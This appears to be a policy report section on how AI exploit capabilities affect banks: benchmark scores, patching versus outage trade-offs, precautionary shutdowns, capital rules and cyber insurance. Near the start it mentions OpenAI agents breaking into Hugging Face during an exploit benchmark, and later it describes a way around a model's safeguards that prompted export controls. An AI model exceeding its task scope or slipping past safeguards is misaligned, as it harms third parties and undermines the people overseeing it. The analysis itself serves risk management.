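Crisanto and colleagues estimate that the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it has shrunk from weeks to minutes. To show what current models can do, they cite ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cases built from real vulnerabilities. In each case, an AI agent receives evidence that a particular flaw exists and has to produce an exploit with a real effect, such as running unauthorised code. OpenAI's agents were working on a version of this benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face.

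| Model | Working exploits | Share of the 898 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17% |

The benchmark tests exploitation, which is the step that matters once a patch is public, since by then attackers know that the flaw exists. It counts successes but doesn't measure how long they take, so it doesn't establish that exploitation takes minutes.

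The scores in the table are out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also reports a perfect score on a different test, ExploitBench, but noze points out that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The lower score is more relevant here because a firm hurrying to install a patch is usually dealing with a new flaw.

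Many firms were fixing software flaws too slowly to keep out even human attackers. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches and stolen credentials in 13%. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

An exploit is only one part of an attack, because an intruder usually has to combine several weaknesses to reach anything valuable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well models do this in simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest network so far, which has stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models to take control of the research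 department's systems, and they had to work out how.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

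Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into an outer system.

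Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It succeeded in 52% of the exercises that tested evading detection, about the same as its predecessor's 51%. A company with a good security team may therefore still catch an AI-driven intruder, but it can no longer assume that the intruder will need weeks of skilled work to find a way in.

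Official advice has changed accordingly. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He does not, however, regard the AISI result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

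### Patching faster than anyone can test

In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, explains how this haste could cause outages. Two delays used to protect defenders. Someone who finds a serious flaw often gives the software maker up to 90 days to prepare a patch before announcing the flaw. After the announcement, attackers traditionally needed more time to write an exploit and adapt it to a particular firm.

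AI shortens the time between the release of a patch and an exploit for the flaw it fixes. A model can compare the old and new versions of a program to find which code changed and therefore where the flaw was. The ESRB cites reports that current models can go from patch to exploit in well under a day. If a bank needs a week to test the patch, attackers have several days to use the flaw. The bank can shorten that period only by testing less, which makes the patch more likely to break something.

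AI also increases the number of patches. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives examples from May. Mozilla reported fixing 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually announces fewer than five vulnerabilities a month but announced 26, most of which AI models had found. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May, and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers.

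When a bank installs more patches and installs them more hastily, the two effects on its outage risk multiply. Suppose the bank in the example installs 20 patches a month on its payment systems, and one in 200 causes an outage.

| Situation | Patches a year | Share that cause an outage | Outages a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 240 | 1 in 200 | 1.2 |
| Three times as many patches | 720 | 1 in 200 | 3.6 |
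| Three times as many, with less testing | 720 | 1 in 100 | 7.2 |

If the bank patches only the most serious flaws, the ESRB warns, attackers may combine several minor ones into a serious attack. Banks also assess each vulnerability separately to decide how urgent it is, and a large number of critical ones could overwhelm the staff who do this. EU rules add to the difficulty by requiring banks to test and validate changes in a set way. These rules are reasonable because poor change control is already a leading cause of technology incidents at banks.

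In a joint statement in May 2026, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury asked firms to assess and fix vulnerabilities faster, more often and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate, while limiting the operational risks of doing so. They also asked boards to learn enough about the most capable AI models to direct investment, and told firms to prepare for large numbers of fixes from their suppliers. Firms that follow this advice still have to decide how much testing they can give up. Neither the security team nor the operations team should make that decision alone, because security staff will worry more about delayed fixes and operations staff about rushed ones.

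### Security updates that caused outages

The best-known precedent is the worldwide computer failure of July 2024, which was caused by a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software rather than by an attack. The ESRB calls it the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. Because the failure happened well before models could write exploits reliably, it shows how much damage one bad security update can do, but not that AI makes such updates more common.

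A December 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, is a closer match because haste played a clear part. Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) recounts that engineers changed the settings of a security tool and sent the change to data centres in hundreds of cities at once. For about 25 minutes, the network failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind it.

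Cloudflare says it wanted to act before attackers could exploit the flaw, but doesn't mention AI in connection with the flaw or the attackers. Three weeks earlier, a routine update to its AI-based bot detection system had caused a longer failure, lasting about two hours and ten minutes. In both cases, the company had applied a change to its whole network at once instead of trying it on a small part first. It has since promised to introduce such changes gradually, as it already did with new software.

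### The outages of November 2026

After a series of failures in the United States in November 2026, many people suspected a common cause. The table draws on KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* and Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). The length of the Microsoft outage comes from Protos' *LIVE* (2026).

| Organisation | Date | What failed | Cause given |
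|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 or 12 November | Email and workplace tools, for nearly 24 hours | Server upgrade that exposed a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | Flights nationwide, for about four and a half hours | Malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Some transactions, which arrived late | Software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | About 150 flights, which left late | Unspecified technology failure |
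| Apple | 17 November | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | Internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Internal network for classified information | Routine maintenance, according to the agency; security patches, according to the director of national intelligence |

The NSA outage is the only one that an official has attributed to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Researchers had used AI to find the flaw the month before, and it could let an attacker take control of a server remotely. Clayton said that some systems had not come back as expected after their upgrades, but he gave this explanation in a television interview, not a technical report. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account because engineers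 often install patches during such maintenance. The agency also said its most important capabilities kept working.

No official or company has made a similar finding about the other five. Microsoft's outage involved a "fix", but according to KSL the company did not say what it was for, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused the outage. Senator Mark Warner saw good reason to believe the disruptions were unintended consequences of making systems safer. The Washington Sun reported that the NSA and Wall Street executives had told members of Congress that fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Cyprus Mail says Reuters could not verify that report. It also mentions recent staff cuts at several of the organisations, but there is no evidence that those cuts caused the failures either.

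The November outages therefore provide one reasonably supported example of the ESRB's argument. They don't show that faster patching caused the whole series.

### Shutting down as a precaution

A firm that has no patch to install, or does not know whether an intruder is already in its systems, can either keep the service running and accept the risk or switch it off. The Bank of England includes shutting down a service as a precaution in one of three scenarios for how AI could affect the financial system. Which scenario turns out to be closest to reality depends on how much further the technology improves, how quickly attackers obtain it and how quickly firms adapt.

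| Scenario | Attackers and defenders | How services could stop without an attack on them |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Major firms and suppliers fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant patching, in which some fixes cause outages |
| Middle case | Large firms adapt, but some smaller suppliers do not | A shared supplier shuts down as a precaution, or connected systems are hard to patch and restore together |
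| Worst case | Attackers gain powerful models quickly and unfixed flaws pile up | Firms take emergency action before anyone has tested the patches properly |

The Bank expects more frequent patching in all three, and more errors as a result. It does not estimate how many hours of service firms would lose.

A bank can lose its payment service when a supplier shuts down to prevent an attack, even if the bank has patched all its own systems. Suppose ten banks send payments through the same small supplier's software, and the supplier learns of a serious flaw that it cannot yet fix. If it shuts down for the weekend, all ten banks lose the service. The supplier might also be too ready to shut down, because it would get most of the blame for a break-in, while the banks and their customers would bear most of the cost of late payments.

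A recent British case is an example of such a shutdown, although it followed a real incident. On the evening of 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions took benefits services offline. Cybernews' *UK government's benefits system taken offline after cyber incident* reports that people could not make new claims for two major benefits the next day, while regular benefit and pension payments were due to continue. The department called the shutdown a precaution and said the incident did not involve ransomware or the movement of money, but it has not disclosed what happened. Kelly (2026), in *DWP cyber attack*, called it an apparent attack, and Engadget describes it as AI-powered but gives no source. Officials caused the outage by switching the services off, but they might not have done so if they had not suspected an intruder.

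The NCSC's advice of December 2026 includes taking old systems offline if their owners cannot scan, patch or monitor them effectively. A bank that followed it would lose any service that still ran on such a system, even if no incident had occurred. But it could choose the date and arrange a replacement first, which it could not do after a break-in.

Automating cyber defences may make unnecessary shutdowns more common. The British joint statement suggests that firms consider automated defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks. The ESRB sees a trade-off, because an automatic response may interrupt a firm's own service, while waiting for a human decision gives an intruder more time.

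Suppose a bank's automated defences examine 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which two are real intrusions. They isolate the payment system in both real cases and, by mistake, in 1% of the harmless ones. That makes about 12 shutdowns a year, about ten of them caused by false alarms. The bank could reduce the harm by letting the software isolate single computers but requiring a person to approve isolating a whole service.

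### Losing a model because others might misuse it

In June 2026, concern about AI as an attack tool led the US to impose export controls that cut users off from AI models they depended on. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

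Accounts differ on who lost access. In the timeline by Crisanto and colleagues, only people who were not US citizens lost access. That matches the order's wording, but Anthropic complied by suspending access for every customer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also reports that the suspension affected every customer.

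The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them too. Nobody had shown Anthropic a case in which the technique led to harm. The government lifted the order after Anthropic added a safeguard against the technique.

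Such controls are hard to aim only at attackers, because a defender who wants to repair a program and an attacker who wants to break into it may both begin by asking a model to find its flaws. The suspension also interrupted Project Glasswing, which had given selected organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models to find and fix flaws in important software. Crisanto and colleagues report that the US government later let 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 remained restricted. Foreign banks in the programme had to wait.

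The immediate harm to other services was probably small. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few firms could have built anything important on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A similar order against a model that banks had used for a year would do much more damage. The ESRB warns that EU institutions cannot assume access to future models, because nearly all the leading developers are subject to the laws of countries outside the EU.

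Governments are most likely to restrict the models that are best at finding and exploiting security flaws, and those models tend to be the most capable overall. A bank that uses the newest model for every task therefore risks losing access in a way it could partly avoid. Payment screening does not require a model that can break into networks, so the bank could run it on an older or smaller model and keep the newest for work that can wait.

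### Whether defenders' use of AI reduces disruption overall

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and attackers can't exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed. On this view, a temporary increase in patching and a few more outages are acceptable in return for fewer break-ins later. The ESRB expects the defensive benefits to outweigh the offensive ones in the long run, as they did with earlier technologies. In the short and medium term, it expects attackers to have the advantage because defenders have to test changes, wait for suppliers and maintain old systems that were not designed to be secure.

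Patching prevents some attacks. Crisanto and colleagues describe how one attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker stole data on up to 195 million people. Standard measures such as patching could have dealt with many of the weaknesses involved. Attacks may also be increasing. The insurance broker Marsh told reporters that its clients had 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May.

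The increase in patches may be temporary. If AI finds old flaws faster than developers create new ones, the number of patches should eventually fall, and so should the number of outages from patching. The Bank of England, however, advises firms to plan for a lasting increase. Even the existing flaws seem likely to take a long time to clear, since by late May Anthropic had reported only 7% of the possible vulnerabilities it had found, though some of the rest may be false alarms.

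Firms can also make fast patching safer. The bank could install each patch on 2% of its servers, watch them for an hour, and then update the rest. If this caught four out of five bad patches before they did noticeable harm, the 7.2 outages a year in the earlier example would fall to about 1.4, close to the original 1.2. The other servers would be exposed for an extra hour, which is much better than an extra week. The method works less well for old central systems that the bank cannot update in parts. For those, the bank may need to schedule more downtime. Crisanto and colleagues note that one industry body wants people to accept such downtime as a sign of responsible security.

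Without such precautions, whether shorter testing is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. If the bank tested each patch for one day instead of 14, the failure rate would double, adding 3.6 outages a year at £500,000 each. Across 720 patches, it would also remove 9,360 days on which attackers could use a known flaw (720 × 13). A successful attack would cost £20 million.

| | Low threat | High threat |
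|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers use a given unpatched flaw on a given day | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Extra outages a year | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Cost of those outages | £1.8 million | £1.8 million |
| Attacks avoided a year | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Losses avoided | £0.4 million | £3.7 million |
| Net result of patching faster | £1.4 million worse | £1.9 million better |

The two results are equal when the daily chance is about 1 in 104,000. The figures are invented, but they show why AI could justify more outages. If AI makes each flaw ten times as likely to lead to an attack, a policy that used to lose money may start to save money.

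Under the high threat, the bank would suffer about 18 extra outages in five years and avoid about one attack. Nobody would notice the avoided attack, so the bank's managers might respond to the outages by slowing down patching just when fast patching had become worthwhile.

### Records that would show whether faster patching pays

Outage counts alone cannot show whether faster patching is worthwhile, because they would rise even if it were. For each patch, researchers would need to know when it became available, how long the firm tested it, when the firm installed it and whether it caused an outage. They would also need to know whether attackers used the flaw it fixes, against which firms, and how long those firms had gone without the patch. Current incident forms can record that a change went wrong, but they would also have to record whether the change was an urgent security fix.

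Comparing firms that patch quickly with those that patch slowly could mislead. Firms patch fastest when a flaw is already under attack, so fast patching might appear to cause attacks. Large firms may also have both better testing and more attackers. In a fairer test, each firm would split similar systems into two groups, choose at random which group received each non-emergency patch after one day and which after a week, and record the failures and break-ins in both.

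Successful attacks are rare, so many firms would have to take part. In the high-threat example, 500 banks that patched faster would avoid about 94 attacks a year but suffer about 1,800 extra outages. Differences of that size would be fairly easy to detect.

The records should also include precautionary shutdowns, with the hours lost and whether investigators later found an intruder. Slow patching can cause these shutdowns too, if a firm has to switch off a service because it hasn't yet fixed a flaw. Researchers would also have to put a value on stolen data. Faster patching would do more harm than good if failed updates caused greater losses in systems patched early than break-ins, stolen data and emergency shutdowns caused in systems patched late, and if this remained true in firms that introduced patches gradually.

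## What the distinction changes in controls, reporting, capital and insurance

Patching is one of several decisions in which a bank must weigh reliability against security. The cause of a failure can also affect what the bank must tell its supervisor and how much its insurer pays, but it has almost no effect on the capital that international rules require the bank to hold.

### Controls that serve both purposes

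A single map of AI dependencies shows operations staff which services will stop if a model fails, and security staff what an intruder could reach by taking the model over. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that supervisors want euro zone banks to map how they and their suppliers use AI, and to be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some banks still had significant gaps in October.

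Supervisors are also pressing banks to be ready to rebuild their systems from scratch. In a "bare metal" recovery, staff start with computers that hold no software and install a trusted copy of the operating system, then the bank's applications, and finally its data from a protected backup. The chair of the Financial Stability Board stressed this ability in an August letter to G20 finance ministers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026). In the letter, the chair also told firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them at once.

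British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to consider plans for separate systems but do not intend to add new requirements. Khaleej Times describes these systems as entirely independent of a bank's main technology and expensive to build and maintain. The European Central Bank went further, giving large banks until 31 October 2026 to submit action plans on AI-related cyber threats (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

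The supervisors have attacks in mind, but a bank could use the same method after a faulty update that left its computers unable to start. The method has two limits for a service that relies on AI. A bank cannot rebuild an outside provider's model because it has no copy, so it needs a downloaded model or a simpler technique such as fuzzy matching. Restoring a backup also restores any errors that were in the data when the bank made the copy. If someone began tampering with the file of past decisions 60 days ago and the bank keeps copies for 30 days, every copy contains false entries. An unnoticed software bug could corrupt the copies in the same way.

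Separate budgets can lead a bank to reject a control that is worth buying. Suppose a recovery system costs £3 million a year and reduces expected annual losses from attacks by £2 million and from accidents by £1.5 million. The security team and the operations team would each find it too expensive, although it would save the bank a net £500,000 a year.

### Controls that help with one and hurt the other

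Other controls reduce one kind of failure and make the other more likely or more harmful.

| Control | Effect on accidents | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Second AI provider | Shortens outages | Adds another company that an attacker could break into |
| Fixed version of a model | Prevents unexpected changes | Delays fixes for known weaknesses |
| Full logs of prompts and answers | Help engineers find faults | Help investigators, but give thieves more to steal |
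| More staff with power to override the model | Speeds up repairs | Gives attackers more accounts to take over |
| Recovery site cut off from the main network | Can slow recovery | Keeps intruders away from the backup |

The effects of a second provider are easy to calculate. Suppose a bank's two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are down for:

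0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year

Now suppose that 10% of each provider's downtime has a shared cause, such as a cloud company that hosts both. They are down together for that 0.05% of the time, and also whenever their separate failures happen to coincide:

0.05% + (0.45% × 0.45%) ≈ 0.052% of the time, or about 4.6 hours a year

A small shared cause therefore makes joint outages about 21 times as long. The bank is still much better off than with one provider.

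For attacks, the second provider has the opposite effect. If each provider has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

What an attacker gains from a compromise depends on how the bank combines the two models. The table assumes the same shared downtime as before.

| Arrangement | Hours a year without a decision | Yearly chance that an attacker can release payments | Yearly chance that a thief can read payments |
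|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 44 | 1% | 1% |
| Second provider as a backup | 4.6 | Up to 1.99% | Up to 1.99% |
| Both models must clear each payment | 83 | 0.01% | 1.99% |

The backup's figures are upper limits because it normally handles few payments. An attacker who controlled it might have to disable the main provider first. Requiring both models to agree makes a wrongful release very unlikely, but then an outage at either provider stops decisions. The 0.01% figure assumes that no single attack, such as tampering with a file used to tune both models, can compromise both.

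A backup reduces the time the bank spends without a model by about 39 hours a year, which is worth about £390,000 at £10,000 an hour. It also raises the yearly chance of a compromise by as much as 0.99 percentage points. At that maximum, the added risk would cancel the saving if a compromise cost about £40 million.

### When a check is unavailable

A bank also has to decide whether to let payments through (fail open) or hold them (fail closed) when it cannot check them. The bank in the example has little choice but to hold them, because sanctions law still prohibits it from paying a listed company during a screening outage. It might reasonably let a different check fail open, such as a model that looks for unusual card spending.

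Letting payments through unscreened when the model is down (failing open) is much more dangerous if someone can cause the outage. Suppose 100 payments to sanctioned companies reach the bank in a year. An accidental one-hour outage would let through about 0.01 of them on average (100 / 8,760). A sanctioned company that could knock out the model would have all its payments sent during that hour.

Failing closed prevents this, but it gives anyone who wants to disrupt the bank a reason to overload the model. At 1,000,000 payments a day, about 41,700 would be delayed for each hour of the outage. A tested fallback lets the bank avoid both outcomes for as long as it can handle the payments.

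Deciding whether to shut down an AI system is harder when the system is an agent, because it may be partway through a task. Stopping it at once might leave money withdrawn from one account but not paid into another. If the agent is merely faulty, the bank might let it finish or reverse the transaction first. If an intruder may be controlling it, the bank should cut it off immediately and have staff repair the transaction by hand. Khaleej Times reports that US regulators are asking banks how they limit agents' actions, whether people still take part in key decisions, and how the bank can shut an agent down.

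### Reporting an incident

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires three reports on each major incident under DORA, whatever the cause:

- an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it;
- an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed, and an update when normal activity resumes;
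- a final report within one month of the latest intermediate report.

Suppose the bank notices at 9 a.m. on Monday that its model is releasing the wrong payments, and classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m. It must notify its supervisor by 7 p.m. If it notifies at 7 p.m., the intermediate report is due by 7 p.m. on Thursday. If the bank does not realise until Wednesday that the incident is major, it has four hours from then to notify. The deadlines run from when the bank becomes aware of the incident or classifies it, so errors that went unnoticed for weeks would not make its report late.

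If an incident has a malicious cause, the bank must also describe the attacker's techniques and any indicators of compromise in its intermediate report. These indicators are traces, such as a file or network address, that can reveal the same intruder elsewhere. The bank can meet the first deadline without knowing whether it was attacked, because it has to give the incident's origin in the initial notification only if that information is available, and it doesn't have to give the root cause until the final report.

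Malice can, however, affect whether the bank has to report an incident. Under a companion regulation, 2024/1772, an incident that affects critical services is major if it involves malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data losses. Without such access, it has to meet at least two thresholds, such as those for duration and the number of clients affected. A bank may therefore have to report a brief intrusion that no customer noticed, but not a brief outage that many customers noticed.

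The cause of an incident matters more under US critical infrastructure law. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). US law defines an incident as something that jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority". A break-in at a power company's AI provider fits that definition, but a mistake by a provider's engineer who had permission to change the system probably does not. An operator might therefore have to judge the cause before it knows whether the 72-hour deadline applies.

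The final American rule could clarify this, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency missed the legal deadline of October 2025. The date slipped to May 2026, and officials then decided to adjust the process after a backlash from industry (The Record, *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*). The agency held further public meetings in June and hoped to finish in September. The rule was still not final on 4 September (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*).

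The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, deals with the uncertainty better because operators need only report a suspicion, which they can correct later. They must send an early warning within 24 hours that states whether they suspect a malicious or unlawful act.

### The Basel capital formula

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* sets the amount a bank needs for operational risk:

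operational risk capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator measures the size of the bank's business. It adds up amounts for interest and dividends, for services, and for gains or losses on financial assets, averaged over three years. The component is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. In Canada's version of the rules, OSFI's *Operational Risk* (2023), the country's banking supervisor writes out the multiplier as:

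multiplier = ln(*e* − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

BIC is the business indicator component. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years. The natural logarithm, ln, makes the multiplier rise more slowly than losses do.

Suppose a bank has a business indicator of €2 billion, so its business indicator component is €270 million (€120 million + €150 million). Its operational losses have averaged €18 million a year. Fifteen times that is also €270 million, so the multiplier is 1 and the bank needs €270 million of capital. Then a fault in its screening model costs it an extra €180 million.

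| | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual losses | €18 million | €36 million |
| Loss component | €270 million | €540 million |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1.24 |
| Capital required | €270 million | €335 million |

The formula has no term for the cause of a loss, so the bank needs the same extra €65 million whether an intruder poisoned the model or the provider released a bad update. In both cases, the loss stays in the average for ten years. The Basel event types matter for the bank's records but do not change the result.

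In many countries, past losses do not affect the multiplier either, because the Basel standard lets supervisors set it to 1 for every bank. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* lists Canada, Switzerland and Singapore among the places that count past losses, and the EU and Australia among those that do not. Britain will also exclude past losses when its new rules start in January 2027. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-9* (2026) says a US proposal from March 2026 bases the requirement on "business volume", and the formula given by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) has no multiplier for losses.

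With the multiplier fixed at 1, the bank in the example would still need about €270 million in capital after its loss, though the requirement could rise by up to €9 million because operational losses count among the expenses in the business indicator.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority argued for ignoring past losses partly because rare, very large losses are poor predictors of other rare losses, and old losses become less relevant as a bank's business changes. *Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?*, a Risk.net article, adds that the worst problems can enter the record too late to help. For example, Credit Suisse featured prominently in a 2022 ranking of banks but not in earlier ones. AI makes past losses even harder to rely on, because a bank that started using a model last year has hardly any relevant losses to count.

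The formula does not account for reliance on AI either. The business indicator leaves out staff costs and fees for outsourced IT. A bank could replace most of its analysts with one outside model and need no more capital until something went wrong.

The cause can still affect capital indirectly, through the size of the losses. The Basel standard counts only losses of at least €20,000, and supervisors may raise that to €100,000 for larger banks. Twenty outages that cost £50,000 each would count at the lower threshold but not at the higher one, while a single £300 million attack would count at both. A bank can also ask to exclude a past loss that is no longer relevant, but exclusions are meant to be rare, and the supervisor considers whether the cause of the loss could arise elsewhere in the bank.

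Banks can take more account of the cause of a loss in their own estimates. Huwyler assigns attacks and ordinary failures to the same loss categories, so that a firm can add up the losses, but models how they develop over time differently. Drift, for example, builds up continuously, while a prompt injection is a single event. Supervisors can also set extra capital for an individual bank, which the Prudential Regulation Authority considers more flexible for large losses than the multiplier.

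Insurance is another indirect link between the cause of a loss and the capital a bank needs. Insurers often ask who or what caused a loss, and the Basel standard counts losses after subtracting any insurance payment the bank has received. If an insurer had paid €100 million of the €180 million loss in the example, the bank would need about €302 million of capital instead of €335 million.

### What cyber policies cover

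Cyber policies that cover lost income commonly distinguish a security failure, such as a break-in, from a system failure that nobody intended. They also distinguish the customer's own systems from those of its suppliers. The British Kendo Association's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026) shows all four combinations:

| Cause | Limit for its own systems | Limit for a supplier's systems |
|---|---|---|
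| Security breach | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| System failure | £500,000 | £100,000 |

Cover under this policy depends more on whose system failed than on why it failed. A firm that relies on an outside AI model would have only a fifth as much cover for that model's failure as for a failure of its own computers.

The policy also has an eight-hour waiting period, as does Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025), which covers up to £250,000 of interruption losses. Insurers commonly pay nothing for losses during the waiting period. The disruptions in Wu's registry of AI providers lasted 3.6 hours on average, so a policy with an eight-hour wait would pay nothing for a disruption of that length. These policyholders are small organisations, and a bank would negotiate its own terms, but a short outage can cost a bank a lot before any waiting period ends.

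Beazley's *Policy wording* also covers a supplier's security breach or system failure. But the insurer worries about events that hit many customers at once. According to its *Addressing catastrophic cyber risk*, it halves the limit for some smaller customers if a major cloud provider is down for more than 72 hours. The same reduction applies to an attack in which malware spreads through an operating system and severely disrupts a country's essential services.

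### One outage under a real policy

The exact wording of a policy can matter more than its headings. Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy* (2026), a specimen for British customers, has separate limits for malicious and operational failures. Its definitions cover any unplanned outage of the customer's own systems, "including, but not limited to" the listed causes, but they cover a supplier's outage only if it results from a listed cause.

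The malicious list contains unauthorised access, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm the supplier, malicious code and cyber terrorism. The operational list contains accidental damage to equipment or storage media, and the supplier's mistakes in running or maintaining its system. An AI provider would normally count as a supplier, because the policy includes computing resources delivered over the internet.

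If the bank's AI provider is down for 20 hours and the bank loses £50,000 of insured income an hour, it loses £1 million. The specimen leaves the amounts blank, so this example assumes an eight-hour waiting period and supplier limits of £1 million for malicious failures and £250,000 for operational ones. The bank bears the £400,000 lost during the waiting period. The table shows what it might receive for the remaining £600,000.

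| Cause of the outage | How the wording applies | Likely payment |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal breaks in and halts the servers | Malicious failure | £600,000 |
| An engineer makes a bad configuration change | Operational failure | £250,000 |
| A software update is faulty | Operational failure, but the policy excludes losses "resulting solely from" software updates | Disputed |
| Ordinary customers exceed the provider's capacity | On neither list, unless poor planning counts as a mistake | Disputed |
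| The provider shuts down as a precaution | On neither list | Probably nothing |
| A government orders the provider to suspend access | On neither list, and an exclusion for government action may apply | Probably nothing |
| A foreign state's attack severely disrupts essential services in Britain | Excluded if the affected systems are there | Nothing |

The first two rows differ because of the assumed limits, and a bank that bought equal limits would receive £600,000 in both cases. The other rows depend on the policy wording. A malicious cause does not always help the customer, since a sufficiently damaging state attack can remove the cover altogether.

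The policy counts an outage from a precautionary shutdown of the bank's own system as an operational failure if one of the bank's executives reasonably believes the shutdown will limit the economic harm from a security breach. The policy's list for suppliers contains no similar provision.

The bank must also provide "clear evidence" that its loss resulted directly from an event the policy covers. That could be difficult for AI services, because Wu found that providers' status reports rarely give a root cause. To rely on this cover, a bank would need a contract that obliged its provider to explain outages quickly, since the policy requires notice within 60 days of discovering an event and a detailed proof of loss within 90 days.

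The insurer could also dispute a claim if the failure occurs further down the supply chain, because the supplier must own or lease the failed system and directly control it. If the AI provider rents capacity from a cloud company whose network fails, the insurer could argue that the failed system was not the AI provider's. The policy also excludes regional or wider failures of the internet, telecommunications or electricity. The law firm Reed Smith's *Navigating common exclusions in cyber policies* advises customers to limit such exclusions to independent critical infrastructure, and notes that policies can cover outages at IT suppliers.

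This policy covers silent degradation poorly. Its definitions of supplier failure include "degradation of service", but the bank can claim only if its own business was interrupted or suspended. If it kept sending payments while the model gave wrong answers, it might have no claim for lost income. This part of the policy also does not cover fines or compensation owed to others, which could be the largest costs of releasing payments to sanctioned companies.

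### AI exclusions and AI cover

None of the 21 exclusions in Tokio Marine HCC's specimen policy mentions AI. The insurer would treat an AI provider's outage like an outage at any other technology supplier, and would treat a break-in the same way whether or not the criminal had used AI.

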